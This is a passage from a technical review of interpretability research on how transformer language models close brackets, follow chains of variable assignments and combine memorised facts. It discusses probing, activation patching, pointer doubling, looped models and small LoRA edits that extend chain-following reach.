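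This stack is much less accurate than one a program would keep. A linear probe at layer 5 identified the type of the outermost open bracket with 79% accuracy, but the type of the fourth one in with only 50%. One of the heads that read the bracket type attended most to the matching opening bracket in 18% of cases, averaged over distances from 2 to 24 symbols. Sharma and colleagues' small Dyck models attend to the top of the stack far more consistently. The removed directions may also have held some information about recent symbols, because the bracket on top of the stack is often the symbol the model has just read.

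Ji and colleagues didn't trace this circuit on real code, and Jiang only probed for bracket counts in it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that context is often enough to predict the next bracket in code, so a model may also need its record of open brackets less often there.

### Model size and newer models

Size alone is a poor predictor of how well these models close parentheses. At depth 3, GPT-2 Small gets 49% right, while GPT-2 XL, which has about twelve times as many parameters, gets none right. At depth 4, Llama2-7b scores 1% and CodeLlama-7b scores 87%, although they are the same size.

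CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code, and the two models share some components that help close parentheses. Neuron 11 in layer 19 is accurate at nesting depths 1 and 4 in both. Attention head L30H0 is accurate at depths 2 and 3 in Llama 2 and at all four depths in CodeLlama, so the training on code apparently extended its accuracy to depths 1 and 4.

Larger models generally needed fewer amplified heads. About five were enough for GPT-2 XL, CodeLlama and Pythia at depth 4, but amplifying sixty did not fix GPT-2 Small. The trend is loose, since Llama 2 needed about ten despite being much larger than GPT-2 XL. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-2 Medium, saying in one place that it needed more than ten and in another that ten were enough. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain why the method failed on GPT-2 Small, whose heads were about as accurate and as noisy as those of GPT-2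 Medium, where it worked.

Rai and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Dou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, as evidence that models such as GPT-4 and Phi-3 still made simple syntax errors. None of the work discussed here reports how often the large code models of 2025 and 2026 leave brackets unbalanced, or traces how these models close them.

The closest result for a more recent model comes from a different task, judging whether strings of parentheses are balanced. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. The model was right on all 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols. At 11 symbols, it accepted as balanced a string of opening parentheses followed by closing ones, which can't balance because 11 is odd. The version that reasons before answering often made the same mistake in the web interface.

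A model writing code has function names and arguments to guide it, which are missing when it judges a string of parentheses. Sato's measure is deliberately strict, since a single error sets the limit. If GPT-5.2's tokenizer groups parentheses, as those of the seven older models do, the model must also account for how many symbols each token contains. We therefore can't tell from the error whether GPT-5.2 lacks a mechanism for nesting or miscounts the symbols it receives.

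## How does a transformer follow a chain of variable assignments?

Evaluating w in `k=2; j=k; w=j` takes three lookups of the same kind, from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. Each result replaces the previous name, so there is nothing left to compute after the last lookup returns 2.

If the assignments also included arithmetic, a reader working back from the last variable would have to remember unfinished calculations. To find w in `k=2; j=7-k; w=20-j`, the reader has to remember "20 minus" while looking up j, and also "7 minus" while looking up k. The inner subtraction is then done first (7-2=5) and the outer one second (20-5=15), as in the nested expression `20-(7-2)`. Plain chains test only whether a model can repeat a lookup, which isn't trivial for a network with different weights in every layer.

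### Learning in three phases

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and the last line asks for the value of one letter, as in `#w:`. The queried chains have lengths from 1 to 4, with equal numbers of each length.

The lines outside the queried chain are distractors. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could get the answer without tracing the chain, for example by choosing the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore extended chains with a probability proportional to the cube of their length, which makes a chain of three assignments 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. As a result, most programs contain several long chains, so length alone doesn't identify the answer.

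The model's accuracy on new programs rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, nearly at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favours the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Follows the chain |

The first line always holds a digit, because it has no earlier variable to refer to, and chains that start early have the most chances to grow. In the second phase, the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than on single assignments, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that traces chains.

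Five more training runs from different random seeds went through the same phases at similar times. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out 10% of the possible pairings of variable and number. The model did equally well, so it had not simply memorised the pairings.

### The path of one number

One of the paper's examples contains the chain `b=8; q=b; z=q` and asks for z. Wu and colleagues traced the 8 by activation patching, using a second run with a different digit in its place. The number takes this route:

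1. It starts at the `8` in `b=8`, and is still only there when layer 6 begins.
2. Head 5 in layer 6 (written 6.5), with some help from head 7.7, copies it to the `b` in `q=b`.
3. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry it to the `q` in `z=q` and on to the `z` in the query.
4. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the colon, where the model makes its prediction.

The list is a composite, because Wu and colleagues identified the heads from many programs and not from this one alone.

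The number travels forwards through the program, from the constant towards the query. Attention in this model reaches only earlier tokens, so the vectors on the line `z=q` can't depend on which variable is queried on the last line. If the model carries numbers along the chain that leads to the queried variable, it must also carry them along the distractor chains.

This doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that the model tracks only the relevant variables. Wu and colleagues base that suggestion on the poor results of probes meant to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned variables right and the complete table of values right 9% of the time. But the probes would also fail if the table were spread across the program, with each line holding the value of its own variable. The patching results point to such a table, which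 the model seems to fill in as it reads forward through the program.

### Names and numbers in the residual stream

For the model to find a variable's value later, it has to store the variable's name with the value on each line. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors at the token to the right of the equals sign. They reduced these vectors to 256 components, then trained sparse classifiers to pick out the useful ones. Ten components were enough to identify the number, and 26 were enough to identify the name of the variable on the left.

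Wu and colleagues then swapped only those components between programs. The swaps succeeded 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names, so the model uses both kinds of information and stores them at least partly apart. They report no comparison with randomly chosen components, and such swaps can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Storing names and numbers separately suggests how the lookup works. At the `b` in `q=b`, a head can search for an earlier token tagged with the name b and copy its number, 8. The vector already carries the tag q, so for later layers the line is equivalent to `q=8`, and a head at the `q` in `z=q` can copy the 8 in the same way. The paper describes the residual stream as addressable memory because the name serves as an address and the number as the content.

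Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps of the chain. This is good evidence of reuse, since a head specialized for one level would take part in only one of them. But each head runs only once per forward pass, and two successive steps always take two layers, so head 8.3 can't perform both steps for the same number. It must perform the second step for some numbers and the third for others.

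### The surviving shortcut

The model never completely stops using the shortcut of answering with the first line's digit. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more assignments, layer 1 copies the digit directly to the colon. Replacing the vector at the colon as it enters layer 2 changed the answer more than 80% of the time, even at the end of training. The model relied less on the similar shortcut for line 2 as the general mechanism developed.

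In these patched runs, every line of the chain still held the original digit. If the chain mechanism had also passed its result to the colon in layer 11, the original digit would have competed with the new one there. This evidently happened rarely. The model seems to use the first line's digit as a default answer and override it when the queried chain starts on another line.

The default works only in programs of about the usual length. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines, and accuracy stayed high if the answer was on line 2 or later. If it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A model that always repeated the first line's digit would get all of those right, so this model probably finds the first line by its distance from the query. Its position encoding represents distances between tokens, and in training the first line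 was always the same distance from the query.

### Four steps and more

For chains of length 4 where the answer isn't on line 1, patching traces the number only from the constant to the next assignment in the chain. The model still gets these programs right, so the number, or something equivalent, must reach the colon.

The value may travel by two routes at once, so that patching a single position leaves the other route to supply the original digit. Or the model may shorten the chain by moving variable names. In `a=5; b=a; c=b; d=c`, it might record at the line for d that c stands for b. It could then fetch the 5 directly from the line for b, without needing to store it at c. Patching with a changed constant can't reveal this, because the names are identical in both runs. Wu and colleagues don't test either explanation.

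The paper describes the model as able to trace chains "to any depth", and an appendix partly supports this. The model was trained on chains of at most 4 assignments, and it kept high accuracy on chains of up to 13 unless the answer was in the opening lines. In those cases, accuracy fell as the chains got longer.

The mechanism traced above can't explain this result. In a chain of 13 assignments, the number has to be copied 12 times to reach the last assignment and at least once more to reach the colon. The model has 12 layers, and the heads that pass numbers from line to line are in only a few of them. The model must be skipping steps or finding the answer in some other way.

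Longer chains also make the test easier in one respect. If the programs kept their usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, including the first line with its digit, so at most four digits would appear in the program. A model could then nearly always answer correctly by choosing the digit at the end of the longest chain, the shortcut that the training programs were designed to prevent. A stricter test would put two chains of eight in the same program. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) uses programs with two or three separate chains to measure how far pretrained models can follow them.

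### Doubling the distance

A transformer can follow a chain in far fewer layers than it has steps if each line updates the name it points to. Let P₀(v) be whatever stands to the right of v's equals sign, and let a number point to itself. In each round, every variable replaces its pointer with the pointer of the variable it points to:

$$P_{r+1}(v) = P_r(P_r(v))$$

P₁ covers two steps of the chain, P₂ covers four and P₃ covers eight. For the program `a=7; b=a; c=b; d=c; e=d; f=e; g=f; h=g`, the rounds look like this:

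| Variable | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| b | a | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| c | b | a | 7 | 7 |
| d | c | b | 7 | 7 |
| e | d | c | a | 7 |
| f | e | d | b | 7 |
| g | f | e | c | 7 |
| h | g | f | d | 7 |

In round 3, h points to d, whose pointer has already reached 7, so h reaches 7 too. Without this method, called pointer doubling, passing only the number along would take seven rounds, because h can't get it until g has it. Pointer doubling relies on working out the middle of the chain while both ends are still unresolved, which a transformer can do because it processes every position at the same time. The method resembles the way Liu and colleagues' shortcuts to automata merge neighbouring instructions.

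Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that transformers can use it. In their task, each step finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol right after it. For example, `k=2; j=k; w=j; print w` becomes `k2jkwjw` without the punctuation and the word `print`. Three steps from the final `w` then lead to `j`, `k` and `2`, in that order.

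A transformer can follow a chain of k steps with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and a single head in each. The first layer gives every position a copy of the symbol before it. The second uses these copies to take one step from every position, and each further layer doubles the length of the jump. If k is not a power of two, the network combines jumps that add up to k, such as 1 + 4 + 8 for 13 steps. Following 13 steps takes five layers, and twelve layers are enough for 2,047.

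Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that much faster methods don't exist. They prove that for large k, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide. The proof assumes a standard conjecture that computers working in parallel, each with little memory, need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points.

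Training can find solutions with this kind of growth. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 symbols and up to 16 steps. The four-layer model performed well up to 4 steps, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16. Each of these added layers doubled the range, but the trained models did not use all the available capacity, since the construction would allow five layers to handle up to 15 steps. Their attention patterns also matched the intermediate jumps, though this evidence is correlational.

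Doubling the distance covered at each layer is less necessary when a model has layers to spare. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studied six-layer models that look for a path through a network of points joined by one-way links. It changed one attention weight at a time to reconstruct how information flowed, and found that the models store, for each point, a set of points reachable from it. The layers then merge these sets. A merge can double the distance covered, but the trained models often merged smaller sets than the ones available. A model trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also handle 13 and 14, but no more. The paper's explanation is that training never required the largest merges. Doubling was even less necessary for Wu and colleagues' model, which had 12 layers for chains of at most 4 assignments.

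Sanford and colleagues left open the theoretical question of how training finds parallel solutions. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) have since proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two-layer transformers learn depth-first search when the training data is suitably chosen. Unlike following a single chain, depth-first search requires returning to earlier branching points.

### When the links are memorised facts

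In all of these tasks, the links are in the input. A question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" also forms a chain, but a model may have to get the links from its weights. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on invented facts and on questions that combine two, three or four of them. The models had to answer without first writing down the people in between.

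The larger of the two datasets has 500 people in five tiers of 100. Each of 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, links a person to someone in the next tier. All questions start from the bottom tier, and every individual fact appears in the training data. The models reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on new questions, but only after seeing a large number of examples:

| Facts combined | Possible questions | Smallest training set that gave over 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
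|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The number of training questions rises tenfold with each extra fact, but the number of possible questions rises twentyfold, so training covers a shrinking share of them. The figures are also rough, because the researchers tried no smaller set for two facts, and for four facts the next smaller set was half the size and gave 6.3% accuracy. On the smaller dataset, networks with the dimensions of GPT-2 Medium and Large needed the same amounts of data as the small network.

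The cause seems to be the number of combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for chains of four. But with those relations fixed, each person in the bottom tier always leads to one particular person two tiers up. The model could memorise that link as a single fact, so it may have had fewer lookups to learn.

The order of training also mattered. Models that learned two-fact questions first, then three-fact and then four-fact ones, mastered the four-fact questions with 100,000 examples of them and 132,000 easier questions. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less.

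### One layer after another

Yao and colleagues used patching to find where the model identifies each person in the chain. They replaced the vector at the last token with the corresponding vector from a question that differed in only one of those people. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in the first layer, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Changing the third and fourth had an effect in later layers. Probes could identify all four people from the vector at the last token but did poorly at other positions.

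The layers therefore work in sequence, as in Wu and colleagues' model, but there is no sign that different steps share a component. The dataset doesn't require sharing, because questions always start from the bottom tier. The model needs facts about second-tier people only at the second step and facts about third-tier people only at the third, so it can store each tier's facts in different layers. If the same person could appear anywhere in the chain, the model would need that person's facts in several layers, or some way to make them available at other steps. Assignment chains avoid this problem because attention can read the program from any layer.

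Smaller networks did worse on longer chains. These are accuracies on the smaller dataset, with enough training data for a 12-layer model to succeed:

| Facts combined | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why longer chains need more layers. For some sets of relations, a transformer that combines k facts must have

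$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

layers, where p is the number of bits per stored number, d is the width of the vectors and H is the number of heads per layer.

The proof counts the bits that can pass from the relations to the end of the question. The relations come before the person's name, so the model processes them without access to the name. Any information about them must reach the last four tokens through the attention heads, in at most 4LH vectors of pd bits each. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that produce at least 1.5^k different overall mappings when combined in different orders. Distinguishing that many mappings takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives the bound.

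The theorem assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way for such dependence to help, but it's an open question whether the theorem holds without it. The assumption clearly fails for assignment chains, where the name in the query determines which position a head has to attend to, so the bound doesn't conflict with pointer doubling.

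The theorem is also too weak to explain the table. With vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem also requires k to be at least two less than the number of people, so with 500 people it never implies that more than one layer is needed. The models must need four or five layers in practice because of how they store facts or because of the solutions that training produces.

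A model could in principle use a form of doubling here too, by merging "the teacher of the instructor of" into one mapping before it reads the name. This mapping would have to list an answer for all 100 people in the tier, whereas each line of a program stores a single pointer. The list takes about 664 bits, and a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 12,288. But the patching and probing results give no sign that Yao and colleagues' models combine relations in advance.

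## How far do pretrained models follow such chains, and do size and repeated layers help?

Pretrained language models have read far more code than Wu and colleagues' small model, which trained only on assignment programs, but they follow much shorter chains. Jin, Deng and Wang measured how short in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, a preprint from September 2026. Their programs contain two or three separate chains, each starting from a noun:

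`K=apple; M=river; B=M; C=K; D=C; F=B; print(D)`

D leads to C, C to K, and K to `apple`, so the chain length is 3. The model must output the noun as its next token. All chains in a program are equally long, so a model can't succeed by picking the noun at the end of the longest one.

### What counts as following a chain

Jin and colleagues use two measures. Choice accuracy is the share of programs in which the model ranks the right noun above the nouns of the other chains, so chance is 50% with two chains and 33% with three. Exact accuracy is the share in which the right noun ranks first among all tokens in the vocabulary.

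A model's reach is the longest chain length at which its accuracy is at least 80%, interpolated between neighbouring lengths. Qwen3-8B has a choice accuracy of 83.5% at length 3 and 54% at length 4, so its reach is 3.1.

Reach depends somewhat on the number of chains. If a model solves a share p of the programs and guesses at random on the rest, its choice accuracy with c chains is p + (1 − p)/c. An accuracy of 80% therefore requires p = 0.7 with three chains and p = 0.6 with two. The survey of unmodified models uses choice accuracy with three chains.

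### Larger models and more layers

The survey covers thirteen base models, meaning models that have not been trained to follow instructions. Their reach ranges from 1.4 to 3.6, with a median of 2.2. These are the choice accuracies of eight of them:

| Model | Layers | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 36% | 1.4 |
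| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 52% | 34% | 35% | 25% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 36% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 34% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 36% | 3.6 |

Size helps more consistently with these chains than with closing parentheses. No model in the survey has a shorter reach than a smaller model from its family. But the gains are small. Qwen3-14B has about 23 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B and follows chains about two assignments longer. OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B but the same reach. At length 6, every model in the table has an accuracy close to that of guessing.

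Jin and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 292 billion parameters and 43 layers. Its reach is 4.0, and its choice accuracy falls to 42% at length 6 and 38% at length 8. The survey does not include the largest commercial models of 2026.

### More loops

Looped transformers seem better suited to this task, since following a chain means repeating the same lookup. Jin and colleagues tested two sizes of Ouro, a language model trained to run its whole stack of layers four times. With three chains, reach changed as follows:

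| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, 24 layers per loop | 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B, 48 layers per loop | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Ouro-2.6B had a shorter reach than Qwen3-8B even after five loops, although it had then applied 240 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. Huginn, which repeats a core of four layers, had a reach of only 1.4 to 1.6 after 8, 16 or 32 repetitions, even with just two chains.

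Misunderstanding what kind of answer to give explains only part of the models' failure. Showing Ouro-1.4B four solved programs raised its exact accuracy on chains of length 1 from 3% to 100%, but its reach never exceeded 3.3.

### Where the default computation stops

Jin and colleagues traced the unmodified computation in the most detail in Qwen3-8B. This computation has one part that runs along the program, another that runs at the query, and a final copying step.

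Each assignment in the program passes on information about which chain it belongs to. To track this, the researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the variable to the right of each equals sign, which they call the pointer. They counted an assignment as readable if a probe could identify its chain with 75% accuracy when there were two chains. In Qwen3-8B, the second assignment in a chain is readable from the start, the third from layer 9, and the fourth from layer 17. No further assignments become readable in later layers. Across the thirteen models, the last readable assignment is the third, fourth or fifth.

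The query can follow one or two more pointers on its own. If the query is for the fifth variable in a chain, it only has to follow the pointer from the fifth assignment to the fourth, because the model has already computed which chain the fourth belongs to. The evidence comes from activation patching, in which the researchers redirected one pointer to another chain, then restored the original vector at different positions and layers. The effect of the pointer nearest to the query moved to the query first, and the effect of the pointer before it moved there later.

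Finally, a late layer copies the noun. Patching shows that the noun's effect stays at the noun's original position until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one assignment or four. Qwen3-8B passes along information about where to find the answer, whereas Wu and colleagues' model passed the number itself from line to line.

The query follows pointers within a short band of layers. A pointer's effect takes about seven layers to leave its own position, and this number hardly changes across models with 16 to 64 layers. That helps explain why the extra 32 layers in the larger OLMo model don't let it follow longer chains. The layers between this band and the copying step still compute something, but they no longer follow the chain. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, masking the query's attention to the pointers in those layers changed accuracy on chains of length 2 by at most two percentage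 points.

### An edit to one layer

Jin and colleagues then added a small trainable operation at the input to one layer, leaving all the model's own weights unchanged:

$$h' = s\,h + BA\,h$$

Here h is the vector at a token and s is a single number. The matrix A reduces h to eight numbers, and B turns these into a vector of the original size, which is added to the rescaled h. Qwen3-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the edit has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 parameters, less than 0.001% of the model. The paper calls it a rank-8 LoRA, after low-rank adaptation, a method that usually modifies weight matrices. The edit applies the same operation to each token separately, so only the model's own attention heads can move information between assignments.

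Training used 1,200 batches of 16 programs, each with two chains of up to 20 assignments. A penalty discouraged the edit from changing the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, and these barely changed. With the edit before layer 14, exact accuracy rose as follows:

| Program | Model | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 12 | Length 16 | Length 20 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, level order | Unmodified | 57.5% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
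| Two chains, level order | Edited | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Two chains, interleaved | Unmodified | 60.0% | 44.0% | 33.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| Two chains, interleaved | Edited | 99.5% | 95.0% | 89.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Three chains, level order | Unmodified | 48.5% | 15.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | – | – |
| Three chains, level order | Edited | 97.0% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

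The rise from 15.5% to 99% at length 24 overstates how much better the model became at following chains. An edit that only taught it to answer with one of the program's two nouns would raise exact accuracy to about 50%, so only the gain from there to 99% requires following the chain. Edits at layer 26 had roughly this limited effect. In a separate comparison at length 24, the model scored 54.5% with these edits and 17.5% unmodified, because the edits taught it to name a noun from the program but left the choice between the two nearly random.

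The order of the assignments matters too. In level order, the first assignments of both chains come first, then the second assignments, and so on, with random order within each pair. A variable's source is always in the pair just before it. The example program at the start of this section is in level order. With two chains, a model could get the answer just by counting how often the chains swap places from one pair to the next. In the example they swap twice, and because two is even, the first variable in the last pair leads to the first noun.

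Interleaved programs merge the two chains at random, which removes the pairs and this counting shortcut. The edited model still scored 76.5% at length 24 without having trained on such programs, so it can't depend entirely on the fixed order, though it is clearly less reliable without that order. With three chains, guessing among the nouns scores 33%, so the 58% at length 16 also reflects real but unreliable chain following.

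### Longer chains and more loops

With a second edit, trained on chains of up to 40 assignments, Qwen3-8B had 98% exact accuracy at length 40 and 88% at length 48 in a single forward pass. Its reach was 50.

The same kind of edit made Ouro's loops useful. Jin and colleagues trained one for Ouro-1.4B using four loops and chains of length up to 40, and applied it in every loop. Without the edit, the model's reach on two-chain programs never exceeded 2.5. With it, the model's reach on these programs, measured by choice accuracy, was 7.4 after two loops, 25 after three and 60 after four (52 in a second training run). With more loops than in training, its reach rose to about 146 after six, and after eight it scored 87% at length 160, the longest tested.

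Extra iterations let the model solve harder problems than it had trained on, which by the criterion from *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* is good evidence of a procedure that can continue. But the procedure can't continue indefinitely. After twelve loops, the same model scored only 91% on chains of length 4, and its reach fell to about 20. Huginn, with an edit trained on chains of up to 24, had a peak reach of 58 after 16 repetitions, but its reach fell to 13 after 64. All these long-chain results use level order.

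Even an ordinary transformer can gain from repeating layers. With a suitably trained edit, running layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B a second time raised exact accuracy at length 64 from 34% to 66%, and running them a third time raised it to 92%.

### How the relay advances

With the edit, program lines continue to pass on which chain they belong to. Jin and colleagues call this process a relay. In Qwen3-8B, it advances through a chain of 16 assignments over seven layers:

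| After layer | Furthest readable assignment | Assignments gained | How far back attention reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 19 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 21 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| 22 | 16 | 3 | 7 |

The last column gives the longest distance at which some head clearly attends more to a line's own chain than to the other chain. No layer extends the relay beyond that distance.

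Suppose the chain is `a=sun; b=a; c=b; d=c; e=d; f=e`. The model has to identify `f=e` as part of the `sun` chain. `f=e` first attends to its parent, `e=d`, the line that defines e, and gets the name d. By a later layer, the parent has picked up further names from its own parent, so `f=e` can also get c. A head can then use the name c to attend directly to `c=b`, three lines back. If `c=b` already carries the chain's identity, `f=e` can copy it even if the two lines in between don't carry it yet.

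Probes support this account. In the edited Qwen3-8B, they can read names from three to seven assignments back at layers 17 to 23, with the nearest names readable first. Their accuracy is low, from 41% down to 14%, but guessing would score 3%. The names do seem to arrive through the parent line, since blocking attention to it in Ouro's second loop lowered accuracy for names four lines back from 29% to 18%, close to the 13% after the first loop.

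Activation patching shows that the relay affects the answer. The researchers redirected the pointer in a chain's second assignment, then restored the original vector at other positions. The later the line, the later the layer at which restoring its vector recovered the original answer. From layer 25 onward, restoring the vector at the query accounted for more than half the effect.

### Connections that stop the relay

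Jin and colleagues tested the mechanism by masking attention between program lines. When they prevented each pointer in Qwen3-8B from attending to its parent line in layers 14 to 22, choice accuracy fell to chance (53%, 48% and 55% at lengths 6, 8 and 12). Masking the corresponding lines of the other chain left accuracy at 99%, 93% and 90%. Masking the parent lines only after the relay had finished, in layers 23 to 29, left accuracy at 100%, 100% and 98%.

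The longer connections help but matter less. In Ouro, masking attention to lines two or more steps back reduced reach after three loops from 17.8 to 9.4. With three chains, masking these longer connections within a line's own chain reduced reach from 12.7 to 7.6, while masking those to the other chains reduced it only to 12.4.

Removing attention heads gave similar results. On interleaved programs of length 16, removing the ten heads in Qwen3-8B that attend most to parent lines lowered choice accuracy from 89% to 53%. Removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 83%.

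### Why this is not pointer doubling

Pointer doubling also lets a line skip over others, but there the distance doubles each round, and after the first round the line no longer needs its parent.

In Qwen3-8B, the distances grow from 2 to 3, 4, 6 and 7. Attention also spreads over several earlier lines instead of jumping to a single one. The parent line remains important after the early layers. In Ouro, masking attention to the parent only in the middle layers, 7 to 15, still cut reach to 5.0. As with doubling, each line can skip further once the lines before it have collected more names, but the distance grows more slowly.

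### Why the edit has to come early

In Qwen3-8B, moving the edit from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced reach from 20.5 to 5.2, even though 15 layers still followed the edit. A relay that has already begun can continue past layer 21, but an edit at layer 21 can't start one.

Ouro shows that an edit's effect depends on whether the vectors still have to pass through the middle layers, not on how many layers remain. An edit before layer 20 does nothing in a single loop, but it works when another loop follows, because the vectors then pass through the middle layers again. To isolate this effect, Jin and colleagues edited only in the last of four loops. The reach was 21.6 at layer 6 and 2.6 at layer 20, where it was almost the same as without an edit.

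They also tried to predict the last workable layer from the unmodified model, using the point where pointers lose half their effect at their own position. The prediction met their preregistered criterion for accuracy in three of four new models. But across all nine models, its average error was 2.22 layers. A rule they found afterwards, choosing the point 48% of the way through the network, did about as well, with an average error of 2.27 layers.

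Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found a related problem with facts stored in a model's weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then look up his spouse. The models usually identified the first person in early layers and the second in later ones, which may not hold the fact needed for the second step. The researchers put a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the model could process it again, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure counts a question as corrected if any tested pair of layers worked, so it is an upper limit on what a fixed procedure would achieve.

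Placement also mattered on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With edits trained separately on such questions, editing layer 6 raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52.9% to 64.3%, while editing layer 30 lowered it to 51.3%. These experiments didn't trace a relay, and much of the improvement may have a simpler cause, because a single fixed vector at layer 14 produced most of the gain from an eight-dimensional edit there.

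### An existing ability or a new one

Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's weights can compute more than its ordinary answers show. The edit might expose an ability that pretraining already created, or training the edit might create a new ability by combining existing parts.

The best evidence that Ouro already had this ability comes from two weaker interventions. In one, the researchers added the same trained vector to every token. This vector can't carry information about a particular program, but it raised reach after four loops from 2.5 to 7.1. In the other, they applied the rank-8 edit only in the first loop. The later loops ran on the original weights and still extended the relay, to a reach of about 25. The original layers can therefore carry out the relay if they receive suitable vectors.

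Other results suggest that training adds something. Heads in the edited looped models attend selectively to their own chain over several lines, while those in the unmodified models don't do so beyond the parent line. Training the edit with more loops also produced a slower relay. After a single loop, Ouro's reach was 12.5 with an edit trained with one loop, 4.4 with two and 1.9 with four. Jin and colleagues also trained small looped transformers from random weights on the same kind of program, and these developed a similar relay. Training on the task therefore encourages this solution, so finding a relay afterward doesn't prove that it was there before.

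Checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining help to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained the same edit at layer 6 of three checkpoints:

| Pretraining tokens | Reach without the edit | Reach with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | below 2 | about 1.5 |
| 84 billion | below 2 | 10.2 |
| 336 billion | below 2 | 23.7 |

The edit's training probably didn't supply the whole ability, because the amount of pretraining mattered too much. At 21 billion tokens, the edited model correctly answered 99% of questions about a single assignment but only 58.5% about chains of length 2, so it could look up a value but couldn't follow a link. Over the next 63 billion tokens, pretraining produced something that the edit could use, even though the unmodified model's reach stayed below 2. How much the edited model's reach grew is less certain, because the best layer for the edit also changes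 during pretraining. With the edit at layer 12, the later two checkpoints reached only 3.3 and 8.2.

Pretraining produces heads that can find a parent line and layers that can use the names those heads retrieve. The gain from adding a constant vector suggests that models can already follow somewhat longer chains than their answers show. For chains of 24 or 160 assignments, the evidence suggests that training makes existing parts work together in a way they normally don't. These edits also depend on the task. Jin and colleagues trained separate edits for programs, invented facts and MuSiQue, although one trained on short programs also worked when the assignments were written in English.

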